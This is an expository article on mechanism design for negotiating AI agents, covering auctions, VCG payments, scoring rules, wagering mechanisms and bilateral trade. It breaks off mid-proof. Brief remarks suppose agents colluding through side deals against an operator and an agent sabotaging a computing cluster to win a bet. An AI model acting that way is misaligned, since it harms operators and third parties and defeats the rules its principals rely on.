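# Mechanism design for allocation and bargaining among AI agents with private information

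## Private information, mechanisms and the properties asked of them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for participants whose interests differ and who each know something the others do not. It starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested play leads to it, whereas ordinary game theory takes the rules as given and works out how the players will behave. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In 1972 he added incentives to the analysis, asking whether self-interested participants would send honest messages.

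AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). Two agents that negotiate may have principals who want opposite things. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that the common technical standards for connecting agents do not address such conflicts. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, governs how an agent connects to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, governs how agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. Both standards specify message formats, but neither gives agents an incentive to be honest or leads them to a good bargain.

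### Three bidders for one block of computing time

Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, want the same block of time on a computing cluster. The block is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C, and each agent knows only its own value. The cluster's operator wants the block to go to the agent that values it most.

If the operator asks each agent for its value and gives the block, free, to the one with the highest answer, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. C gets nothing by answering 4 but might get the block by answering 1,000. A and B can reason the same way, so the operator learns only which agent named the biggest number. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* also considers a rule under which the winner pays what it reported. Exaggerating now costs money, but an honest A pays 10 for something worth 10 and gains nothing, so A will report less. How much less depends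 on what A expects B to report, which depends in turn on what B expects of A. If A guesses badly and reports 6, the block may go to B.

The economist William Vickrey published the remedy in 1961. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. With honest reports A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The possible lies are few enough to check one by one:

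- If A over-reports, at 15 say, it still wins and still pays 7.
- If A under-reports at 8, nothing changes. If it reports 6, it loses the block to B and gives up its gain of 3.
- If B over-reports at 9, it still loses. If it reports 11, it wins, pays A's 10 for a block worth 7, and is 3 worse off.
- If B under-reports, it loses just as it would have done honestly. C is in the same position as B.

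In general, let *p* be the highest report among the other agents. An agent's own report does not affect *p* and determines only whether it buys at that price. An honest report makes it buy when its value is above *p* and stay out when its value is below, which is what it would choose if it could see *p*. No agent has to guess what the others will do, and Vickrey considered this saved effort one of the scheme's main advantages. He also considered charging the third-highest bid but rejected it. Under that rule, B in the example could report 11, win, pay C's 4 and gain 3.

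### The formal definition

Write *t*ᵢ for the private information, or type, of agent *i*. In the auction the type is one number, the agent's value; elsewhere it may be a probability, a cost or a measure of strength. A mechanism consists of the reports that agents may make, an outcome rule *f* that turns the full list of reports *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) into an outcome and, where there is money, a payment *p*ᵢ(*r*) from each agent. The designer fixes all of it before anybody reports. Agent *i* then ends up with the utility

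*u*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*f*(*r*), *t*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*r*),

where *v*ᵢ(*a*, *t*ᵢ) is the value of outcome *a* to an agent of type *t*ᵢ. A misreport is any report that differs from what the agent privately knows or believes. Designers judge a mechanism by several properties, and the table applies the common terms to the second-price auction above.

| Term | Meaning | With values 10, 7 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with money | The outcome has the highest total value | A gets the block: 10, against 7 or 4 |
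| Efficient, without money | No other outcome is better for one agent and worse for none | Giving the block to C for nothing also passes, since any change hurts C |
| Outside option | What an agent gets if there is no agreement | 0 for each bidder |
| Voluntary participation | No agent expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out | Holds: A gains 3, B and C gain 0 |
| Reservation price | The highest price a buyer would pay, or the lowest a seller would accept | 10 for A; 0 for an operator whose block would otherwise stand idle |
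| Surplus | The total gain compared with no agreement | 10, of which the operator gets 7 and A gets 3 |
| Information rent | The extra payoff that keeps an agent from misreporting | A's 3; an operator who knew A's value could charge 10 |
| Budget balance | Payments among the agents sum to zero | Fails among the three bidders, because 7 leaves the group |
| Envy-free | No agent prefers another's share to its own | Holds: at a price of 7, B is indifferent and C would lose 3 |
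| Envy-free up to one item | No agent prefers another's share once one item is taken out of it | Trivial with a single block; useful with many items |

Nisan proves that, when the possible values form a connected range, the allocation rule of a truthful mechanism fixes each agent's payment up to an amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. Any truthful rule that gives the block to the agent with the highest value and charges losers nothing must therefore leave A an information rent of exactly 3. A seller who wants more revenue has to accept a worse allocation. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the second-price auction raises 1/3 on average. A minimum price of 1/2 raises the average to 5/12 but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time.

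### Three strengths of truthfulness

A mechanism is truthful, without qualification, if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every agent *i*, every true type *t*ᵢ, every alternative report *r*ᵢ and every list *r*₋ᵢ of reports by the others,

*v*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ), *t*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ), *t*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ).

Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, and the second-price auction has it. Because the inequality is weak, the property guarantees that honesty is never worse than lying, but some lies can do equally well. For example, A does equally well by reporting 10, 8 or 1,000.

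Truthfulness on average (Bayesian incentive compatibility) is a weaker requirement: honesty must be best for an agent given its beliefs about the others, provided that they are honest. In the earlier example of two bidders with values between 0 and 1, suppose the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. Against an honest rival, a report of *r* wins with probability *r*, so a bidder with value *v* has an expected gain of *r*(*v* − *r*/2), which is highest at *r* = *v*. Honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best if the beliefs are wrong or the reports leak. A bidder with value 0.8 who learns that its rival reported 0.2 does best by reporting just over 0.2 and paying about 0.1, instead of the 0.4 it would pay if it were honest.

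A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises an agent's average gain over the mechanism's own random draws. Suppose that a single agent with value *v* reports a number *r* from 0 to 10, gets the block with probability *r*/10 and pays *r*/2 if it does. Its expected gain is (*r*/10)(*v* − *r*/2), so *r* = *v* is again best if the agent cares only about the average. With a value of 6, an honest report gives a 60% chance of gaining 3, and a report of 8 gives an 80% chance of gaining 2. A cautious agent, such as one whose utility is the square root of its gain, prefers to report 8. The operator could instead draw a price uniformly at random between 0 and 10 and sell whenever the report exceeds it. The chance of sale and the average payment are the same as before, but honesty is now best at every possible price. Nisan calls such a mechanism truthful in the universal sense and notes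 that the difference matters when agents are not neutral towards risk, or when they can see something of the draw in advance.

### The revelation principle

Agents can haggle over many rounds, bluff, or make offers that expire. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Under the revelation principle, a direct mechanism, in which agents simply report their types and honesty is an equilibrium, can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. More complex bargaining therefore doesn't expand the set of equilibrium outcomes a designer can achieve.

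The proof starts with any mechanism that has an equilibrium in which an agent of type *t* sends the message *s*(*t*), and adds a mediator. Agents report their types to the mediator, who sends the corresponding equilibrium messages to the original mechanism. If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting *t*′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending *s*(*t*′) instead of *s*(*t*), which contradicts the equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism. The pay-half rule above is an example. In an auction where the winner pays its bid, two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 are in equilibrium when each bids half its value, and the direct version halves their reported values for them.

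The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, independently extended it over the following years. The principle is most useful for showing what agents cannot achieve through negotiation. If no direct mechanism with honest reports can reach some goal, then no negotiation protocol can reach it in equilibrium, however elaborate the protocol or skilled the agents.

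The revelation principle has limits. The Academy's survey notes that the direct mechanism may have equilibria worse than the honest one. Nisan adds that mechanisms with several rounds can greatly reduce the communication and computation required of participants. The proof also needs a mediator whom everybody trusts with the reports, which is a demanding assumption when two firms' agents meet on a third firm's platform.

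### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The second-price auction is the simplest member of a family that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves completed in the early 1970s. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism the operator collects reported values for every possible outcome and picks the outcome *a*\* with the highest reported total. In the version with Clarke's payment rule, agent *i* then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

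*p*ᵢ = max over *b* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*b*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*),

where each *v*ⱼ is a reported value. The first term is what the others could have had without agent *i*, and the second is what they get with it. In the auction for one block, A's presence costs B the block, which is a loss of 7.

The rule is truthful because it aligns each agent's utility with the total value the operator maximises. Agent *i*'s utility is its own value minus its payment, which equals *v*ᵢ(*a*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*) minus a term that does not depend on its report. When *i* is honest, the operator chooses the outcome that maximises this sum. A misreport cannot raise the sum, and any reduction lowers *i*'s utility by the same amount. If no outcome has negative value for any agent, each agent's utility is also at least zero, so no agent loses by participating.

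The formula also covers cases where "second price" has no obvious meaning. Suppose there are two blocks. A needs both and values the pair at 10, while B and C need one each and value it at 7 and 4. Giving B and C a block each yields a total value of 11, so they win. Without B, A would win both blocks and the others' total value would be 10. With B, it is only C's 4, so B pays the difference of 6. By the same reasoning, C pays 10 − 7 = 3. The operator collects 9, although A would have paid up to 10.

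VCG generally fails budget balance, and returning the money to the bidders can give them a reason to misreport. If the operator of the single-block auction split the 7 equally among the three bidders, B could raise its refund from 2.33 to 3.30 by reporting 9.9, because B's report sets the price. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism can achieve both efficiency and budget balance if truthful reporting only has to be best for each agent on average. According to the Academy's survey, their scheme violates voluntary participation, because some agents would rather stay out once they know their own type. When one buyer and one seller each have a private value, no mechanism achieves efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation together, except in special cases.

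### Private probabilities

Everything so far concerns private preferences. B's value of 7 is a fact about B, so learning it gives A no reason to value the block differently. A reported probability, however, can give A reason to change its own estimate. Suppose the block is worth something only if the cluster stays up overnight, and A thinks this is 90% likely while B says 60%. Because B may have seen a maintenance notice, its report is evidence about the cluster, and A should lower its own estimate.

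The second-price argument no longer holds in this case. Suppose the block has the same true value for all three agents, their private estimates are 10, 9 and 2, and the average of the three is the best available guess. If each agent bids its own estimate, the top bidder pays 9 for a block whose value is best estimated at 7. It won because its estimate was the most optimistic, an effect known as the winner's curse. A sensible bidder therefore has to work out what winning would reveal about the others' information. Nisan notes that most of the standard results fail when one agent's information bears on another's value.

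Two agents may assign different probabilities to the same event because they have different private evidence or because they started from different assumptions. If they have the same data and differ only in their starting assumptions, neither needs to revise its probability on learning the other's. A designer often cannot tell which explains a disagreement.

Anyone can eventually compare a reported probability that the cluster will stay up with what happens, but no later event shows in the same way whether a reported preference is true, such as B's value of 7 for the block. Forecasts can therefore be paid for using a proper scoring rule, under which the forecaster's expected payment is highest when it states its true probability.

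### What random draws can do

If the operator may not charge money, it can draw lots among A, B and C with equal chances. This requires no reports, so the agents have nothing to lie about, but it is inefficient because the average value realised is 7, while the best use yields 10. If a rule uses neither money nor chance, and there are three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on preferences, only a dictatorship is truthful.

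Draws also break ties, and Vickrey's analysis gives tied bidders the same probability of winning.

A mechanism can be designed to reduce the gain from lying. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example of such a gain. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values, the traders can gain by misreporting. A seller who values the object at 0 expects 30 from reporting honestly, because it sells at 10 or 50 with equal probability. If it claims a value of 80, it sells at 90 half the time and expects 45.

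Myerson's remedy applies when exactly one trader reports being eager (a seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100). The trade then goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a profit of 20. An eager trader now expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, so lying brings no gain. Some risk of failure is unavoidable here, because if trade were certain, the eager side would need a profit of at least 25 to stay honest, and the other side would then lose by trading. As a result, a worthwhile sale falls through one time in twelve. The scheme is also truthful only on average, because a seller with value 0 who found out that the buyer had reported 100 would expect 66.67 from lying, against 50 from honesty.

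### The standard assumptions

Most results in the field assume that agents maximise expected utility and care only about their own payoff. The second assumption may fail when the agents' principals compete. In the auction, B may want to report 9 if its principal competes with A's, because doing so lowers A's payoff by 2 without lowering its own.

Where money is used, payoffs are assumed to be linear in it, so gaining or losing a unit changes an agent's payoff by the same amount, however much money the agent has. Spending caps violate this assumption. If A's principal lets it spend at most 5, A cannot honour a bid of 10, and the block goes to another agent.

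The rules stay fixed once announced. A seller who can see the bids might add a false bid of 9.99 and charge A nearly its full value. Vickrey anticipated this and suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller sees any.

The analysis assumes that bidders make no side deals. If they could, A might pay B 1 to stay away and then buy the block for 4, leaving both better off at the operator's expense. Collusion can do much more damage in VCG with several items. In the two-block example, if B and C each report 10, the formula counts neither as causing the other bidders any loss, so both pay nothing. Programs that can message one another freely are well placed to arrange this.

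Mechanism design assumes that agents find the best strategy when there is one. Whether language models do so has to be tested. In Albayaydh and Zhao's trials of second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid one's exact value, one model did so every time and another did so in 3.3% of trials.

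## A fair bet between two agents with different probabilities

Two agents that disagree about how likely an event is can both expect to profit from a bet on it. Suppose Alice assigns probability *p* to the event happening, and Bob assigns probability *q* to it not happening. If *p* + *q* exceeds 1, Alice thinks the event is more likely than Bob does, because he gives it a probability of only 1 − *q*. If Alice bets on the event and Bob bets against it, both expect to gain at any odds that correspond to a probability between 1 − *q* and *p*. Fair odds depend on the agents' private probabilities, so a rule for setting the odds is a mechanism, and either agent may do better by misreporting its probability.

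### Betting at the average

The 2025 forum post *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* shows a problem with the obvious rule, which is to bet a fixed amount at the average of the two stated probabilities. Artem thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, Baani thinks 60%, and neither wants to risk more than $10. At the average of 70%, Artem bets $10 on rain against Baani's $4.29. He expects to gain 0.8 × 4.29 − 0.2 × 10 = $1.43 by his own probability, and she expects to gain the same by hers.

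Now suppose Artem waits for Baani to say 60% and then claims to believe 65%. The average drops to 62.5%, so Baani must put up $6 against the same $10. Artem now expects to gain $2.80 and Baani only $0.40. A claim just above 60% would raise Artem's expected gain to nearly $3.33. Baani has a similar reason to overstate her probability.

Letting one agent name the odds and the other pick a side doesn't help either. The first agent protects itself by naming odds that match its own probability, so it expects to gain nothing whichever side the other takes.

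### Deriving the stakes

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out a rule without this flaw in *Even Odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Let *f* be Alice's stake and *g* Bob's, with the winner taking both. Alice expects a profit of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*f*, and Bob expects *qf* − (1 − *q*)*g*. Garrabrant calls the bet fair if these are equal, which simplifies to

(1 + *p* − *q*)*g* = (1 + *q* − *p*)*f*.

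The stakes must therefore have the form *f* = (1 + *p* − *q*)*h* and *g* = (1 + *q* − *p*)*h*, where *h* may depend on both reports. Fairness alone determines the odds, with Alice's share of the pot equal to (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, the average of the two agents' probabilities for the event. It doesn't determine the size of the bet, which Garrabrant chooses so that the agents have an incentive to report honestly.

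If Alice reports *r* when she believes *p*, her expected profit is

(2*p* − 1 − *r* + *q*) *h*(*r*, *q*).

For honesty to be best, the derivative of this with respect to *r* must be zero at *r* = *p*. That gives a differential equation,

(*p* + *q* − 1) d*h*/d*p* = *h*,

whose solution is *h* = *C*(*p* + *q* − 1). Bob's honesty condition has the same form, so *C* cannot depend on either report. The largest stake the rule can ever demand is *C*, which happens when both agents are certain and disagree. If each is willing to risk up to *d* dollars, then *C* = *d*, and the stakes are

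*f* = *d*(*p*² − (1 − *q*)²) for Alice and *g* = *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²) for Bob.

To confirm that the zero derivative marks a maximum rather than a minimum, suppose Alice's report is off by *c* in either direction. Her expected profit is then *d*[(*p* + *q* − 1)² − *c*²]. Misreporting by *c* therefore lowers her expected profit by *dc*², so honesty is best whatever Bob reports.

In Garrabrant's example, one person is 99% sure of a claim, the other is 67% sure, and each has $25. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.33, the stakes are 25 × (0.9801 − 0.4489) = $13.28 and 25 × (0.1089 − 0.0001) = $2.72, and each side expects to gain $2.56. For the bet on rain, *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and *d* = $10, so the stakes are $2.80 and $1.20 and each side expects to gain $0.40. If Artem claims 65% instead of 80%, he gets better odds, but the stakes shrink to about $0.63 and $0.38 and his expected profit falls to $0.18.

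### Squared surprise

A commenter on Garrabrant's post found a version that is easier to remember, in which each bettor pays the other *d* times the square of its own surprise. If the event happens, Alice's surprise is 1 − *p* and Bob's is *q*, so Bob pays a net *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²), which is his stake under Even Odds. If it doesn't happen, the same calculation gives Alice's stake.

Squared surprise is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. An agent that believes *p* and reports *r* has an expected penalty of

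*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is smallest at *r* = *p*. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule (strictly proper, since no other report does as well). Alice's report has no influence on the penalty that Bob pays her, so subtracting one score from the other leaves her incentive to be honest intact.

Any strictly proper scoring rule could replace the Brier score here. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that, for two agents, every smooth, budget-balanced rule that treats equal wagers alike and strictly rewards honesty must come from such a scoring rule. The Brier score has the added advantage of giving both agents the same expected profit. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the 99% bettor would expect 0.35 units and the 67% bettor 0.89, and losses would have no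 upper limit.

### More than two forecasters

With *n* agents, each can receive its own score minus the average score of the others:

*T*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *S*ⱼ.

The payments sum to zero, and honesty is best for the same reason as before. Another commenter proposed this under Garrabrant's post, but the idea is older. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, set each forecaster's payment to their own score minus the average score of the others.

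Their scheme requires equal stakes and rewards fake identities. An agent facing two rivals raises its expected profit by a third if it enters twice with the same report. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, fixed both problems by letting each agent choose a wager *w*ᵢ, the most it can lose, and weighting the scores by wager. Agent *i*'s profit is

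*w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ),

with scores between 0 and 1. Splitting a wager among several accounts now changes nothing. Two agents that wager *d* each exchange half as much as under Even Odds. In a later treatment, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, showed that the Brier version amounts to a bet between every pair of agents at the midpoint of their two reports, with a size proportional to the gap between them.

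With three agents, the unweighted formula can give one of them a riskless profit. Suppose they report 90%, 60% and 30%, and *d* = $100. If the event happens, the first gains $31.50, the second gains $9 and the third loses $40.50. If it doesn't, the first loses $58.50, the second gains $9 and the third gains $49.50. The second agent profits either way because the other two disagree.

### Money left over

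Under Even Odds, the share of the combined money that is staked equals the gap between the two probabilities. In the 99%-against-67% example that share is 32%, so $34 of the $50 is not staked. Expected profit is proportional to the square of the gap, so two agents who are 10 points apart and have $25 each would each expect to gain 25 cents. One reader who introduced the rule in a betting group reported that two prominent members stopped using it because their bets were so small.

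It is tempting to keep the odds and scale up the stakes until somebody's money runs out. At 99% against 67% this would mean $25 against $5.12, and both sides would expect $4.82 instead of $2.56. But the rule deters lies only by shrinking the bet, so scaling it up again removes the deterrent. If Artem reports 65% and then persuades Baani to multiply the stakes by ten, he expects $1.75 instead of the $0.40 he would have made honestly. Multiplying by 4.48 would already bring him $0.78 for the $2.80 he would have risked anyway. (The post puts this multiple at 7.37, apparently by dividing by Baani's stake instead of Artem's.)

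The agents can protect themselves by fixing *d* before either mentions a probability and never changing the stakes afterwards. If their limits differ, the lower one should apply.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on the original post, raised a harder objection. The unused money is still there after the bet, so the two can always bet again, and if they expect to, their incentives change when they first state their probabilities. Suppose Artem and Baani always follow the official bet with a side bet at the same odds, using the rest of Artem's $10. Together, the two bets are equivalent to a $10 bet at the average. Artem expects $1.43 if he was honest and $2.80 if he said 65%, the same amounts as before the rule was introduced.

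The agents must therefore agree not to scale up the stakes and also be unable to bet again elsewhere. Wei Dai suggested having a third party collect a fee that depends on the reports, so that the agents lose the money. Two programs that can open a new negotiation in milliseconds would need a commitment like this more than two people at a meet-up do.

### Randomised wagers and the double clinching auction

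Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, proved that some version of this problem is unavoidable, because no wagering mechanism without random draws can at once be truthful, never need a subsidy, give every agent a reason to take part, and leave no room for a profitable side bet. Their double clinching auction gives up part of the last property. It adapts an auction format in which bidders with limited budgets secure units gradually as the price changes. In simulations with data from a real forecasting contest, it left much less of the agents' budgets unused than earlier truthful mechanisms did.

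Random draws offer a way around the theorem. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) start with a lottery in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*. The operator calculates what each agent would hold after an ordinary truthful wager, hands out tickets in proportion to those amounts, and draws one ticket to win the entire pot. Average payoffs are the same as in the ordinary wager, so honesty is still best, but every agent can now lose everything and no money is left for a side bet.

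In the 99%-against-67% bet, Alice's holding would be $27.72 if the claim is true, so the lottery gives her a 55% chance of winning the $50. If the claim is false, she has a 23% chance. By her own probabilities, her expected profit is still $2.56, but its standard deviation rises from about $1.60 to about $25. The lottery puts the whole $50 at stake without giving either agent more of the gain from their disagreement, whereas a full-sized bet at honest odds would give each an expected profit of $4.82. The lottery's advantage is that each agent ends with one of two amounts, so even a cautious agent with no other interest in the event wants only to maximize its chance of winning, which it does by reporting honestly.

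Chen and colleagues also propose a gentler scheme. For each agent separately, the operator flips the recorded outcome with a known probability *e*, scores the report against the possibly false outcome, and corrects the score so that the average is right:

corrected score = [(1 − *e*) × score on the recorded outcome − *e* × score on the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2*e*).

A report of 80% normally scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. With *e* = 25%, an agent whose event happened gets 1.26 three times in four and 0.06 otherwise, so its average is still 0.96. The correction widens the range of payoffs, and the operator picks *e* so that some agent can lose its whole wager. Pairing agents at random first rules out side bets, as the paper defines them.

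In simulations with 2 to 50 agents, both randomised schemes put nearly all of the average agent's wager at risk. The double clinching auction did as well only when wagers were equal and there were more than 30 agents, so it is of little use for a bet between two. When a few agents held most of the money, it put only about 60% of the average wager at risk. The table adapts a comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which "weakly" means that an agent may do just as well with some lies as with the truth.

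| Mechanism | Truthful | No money left for a side bet | No riskless profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | Yes | No | No |
| Double clinching auction | Weakly | Nearly, in large groups | Yes |
| Lottery on weighted scores | In expectation | Yes | Yes |
| Flipped outcomes, random pairs | In expectation | Yes | Yes |

The lottery's drawback is that everyone except the winner loses money. Flipping outcomes produced much smaller swings in payoffs and gave accurate forecasters a better chance of profiting, although some still lost money because the recorded outcome was false.

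### Collusion and outside interests

Bettors who disagree can increase their group's total expected payout by colluding to misreport their beliefs, although Lambert and colleagues claimed in 2008 that a group maximises this total only if every member is honest. Their claim is right for a group whose members share a belief. In the three-forecaster example, the 90% and 30% agents could both report 60%. All three reports would then match, nobody would pay anything, and the middle agent would lose its guaranteed $9. The colluders could recreate their original payoffs in a private contract and split the $9, so each would be better off whatever happens. Whoever collects the forecasts would not know that the agents had disagreed.

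Budget balance also weakens privacy. Because the bettors' profits sum to zero, *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that all the bettors but one can pool their results and calculate the remaining bettor's profit exactly. An agent whose principal treats its forecast as a trade secret may have good reason not to bet.

Agents may also care about the event for reasons unconnected with the bet. A constant bonus if the event happens doesn't affect the report of an agent that maximises expected money and cannot influence the event, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But a cautious agent can use the bet as insurance. Suppose Alice has $10, her utility is the square root of her money, and she faces the rain bet in Artem's position. Caution alone leads her to report about 77% instead of 80%. If her principal will also pay her $10 if it rains,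 she reports about 72%, so that she loses less if it doesn't rain and she gets no bonus.

The danger is bigger when a forecast feeds into a decision. A five-point lie costs *d* × 0.0025, or about six cents when *d* is $25, and nearly any interest in the decision will outweigh that. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) adapts the Brier betting rule to groups that must forecast the results of projects and choose among them. The adapted rule's payments still balance, but that alone doesn't stop a forecaster from wanting a particular project to win. Raising *d* helps, if the agents can afford it. An agent that can influence the event can also bet that the cluster will go down, then take it down itself.

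Rivalry distorts reports as well. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* finds that a forecaster who wants to beat another typically exaggerates towards 0 or 1. For example, an agent that cares only about finishing ahead might believe that an event has a 60% chance and that its rival's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. By its own estimate, reporting 60% would put it ahead 52% of the time, while reporting 100% would put it ahead whenever the event happens, or 60% of the time.

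### When the offer of a bet is evidence

The standard guarantees assume that agents don't update their beliefs when they learn what others think. The 2014 paper by Lambert and colleagues considers agents that do. If these agents start with the same beliefs and the total amount wagered is a clue to the outcome, an agent's best report differs slightly from its true belief. The bias vanishes as each agent's share of the money shrinks, so this result doesn't help when two agents hold half each.

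Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, remove the bias in a scheme built for language models. Each model reports a forecast and a wager *w*, and receives *w* × (its score − a baseline − *cw*), where the baseline depends only on the other models and *c* is a constant set by the operator. A model then does best by forecasting honestly, however it forms its beliefs. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2*c*, so wagers can serve as weights in a combined forecast. The scheme gives up budget balance in exchange, so the operator may have to pay out, but its maximum loss is capped at an amount that doesn't depend on the number of models or how much they wager.

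Luo and colleagues asked four copies of a small medical model questions about research abstracts, showing the relevant abstract to only one copy each time. Combining the answers using learned wagers gave 87.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a plain average and 87.8% for a method with access to every copy's internal state. The copies evidently learned when to bet heavily. But the experiment trained only the wagers and kept the forecasts fixed, so it doesn't test whether a model would lie if it could profit from doing so.

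Changing beliefs are a more basic problem for a zero-sum bet such as Even Odds. Suppose Artem and Baani both started at 50% and reached 80% and 60% through independent pieces of evidence. Artem's evidence favours rain by 4 to 1 and Baani's by 3 to 2. Together they favour it by 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, which is higher than either estimate. On the combined evidence, Baani's side of the $2.80-against-$1.20 bet loses 63 cents on average, so she would refuse it if she understood why Artem wanted to bet.

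Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the general result, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. As Lambert and colleagues summarise it in their 2008 paper, agents should not trade in a zero-sum market if they have the same prior (the same probabilities before any private evidence), they update by Bayes' rule, and both facts are common knowledge (all the agents know them, know that the others know them, and so on). For a bet, the proof covers all the situations in which it is common knowledge that both agents accept. If Alice expects to gain in each of them given what she knows, she gains on average across them under the shared prior. The same is true of Bob. But their gains sum to zero, so their average gains cannot both be positive.

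Even Odds therefore makes sense for agents whose priors differ, or who don't reason this carefully about each other. Luo and colleagues treat copies of one model with different documents as agents with a common prior, and different models given the same question as agents with different beliefs. On that view, two copies of a model should compare documents instead of betting against each other. If they belong to rival principals and won't share their documents, a third party has to pay them for their information.

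## Trading one item when both sides hide its value

A seller agent holds one item, such as a reserved block of computing time, and a buyer agent wants it. The item is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer, and each knows only its own value. If they trade at a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*, so the trade creates a surplus of *b* − *s* whatever the price. In the standard example, the two values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and in those cases it exceeds the seller's by 1/3 on average, so trading in exactly those cases yields an expected surplus of 1/6.

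The seller has a reason to overstate its value and the buyer has a reason to understate its own, because each wants a better price. If they exaggerate too much, a worthwhile trade falls through.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can avoid this loss without outside money. The theorem has these conditions:

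- The two values are independent. Each has a continuous density that is positive everywhere on its own interval, and the interiors of the two intervals overlap.
- Each agent knows its own value when it decides whether to take part, and knows only the distribution of the other's.
- Both agents are risk neutral, and their payoffs are linear in money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can be truthful on average, voluntary and efficient all at once without a subsidy. By the revelation principle, no haggling protocol that leaves the agents free to walk away has an efficient equilibrium without a subsidy either.

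The theorem's conclusion can fail if the distributions of values have gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always achieves it. Gaps don't always help, though. In Myerson's example from the first section (0 or 80 for the seller, 20 or 100 for the buyer), no single price allows every worthwhile trade, because it would have to be at most 20 when the values are 0 and 20, and at least 80 when they are 80 and 100.

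Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two agents can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

### Why efficient trade needs a subsidy

The proof works out how much information rent honesty requires. Let *U*(*b*) be the expected gain of an honest buyer with value *b*, and *q*(*b*) its chance of getting the item. A buyer with value *b* that reports *b*′ has the same chance of getting the item as an honest buyer with value *b*′, and pays the same on average, but the item is worth *b* − *b*′ more to it. Honesty is best only if

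*U*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b*′) + (*b* − *b*′)*q*(*b*′).

Swapping *b* and *b*′ gives a matching upper limit, *U*(*b*) ≤ *U*(*b*′) + (*b* − *b*′)*q*(*b*). As *b*′ approaches *b*, the two limits meet, so the buyer's expected gain rises with its value at the rate *q*(*b*). The rule for who gets the item therefore determines the buyer's expected gain at every value, up to a constant. Likewise, the seller's expected gain falls as its value rises, at a rate equal to its chance of selling.

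In an efficient scheme with uniform values, a buyer with value *b* gets the item with probability *b*, and a seller with value *s* sells with probability 1 − *s*. Their expected gains are therefore

*b*²/2 plus a constant for the buyer, and (1 − *s*)²/2 plus a constant for the seller.

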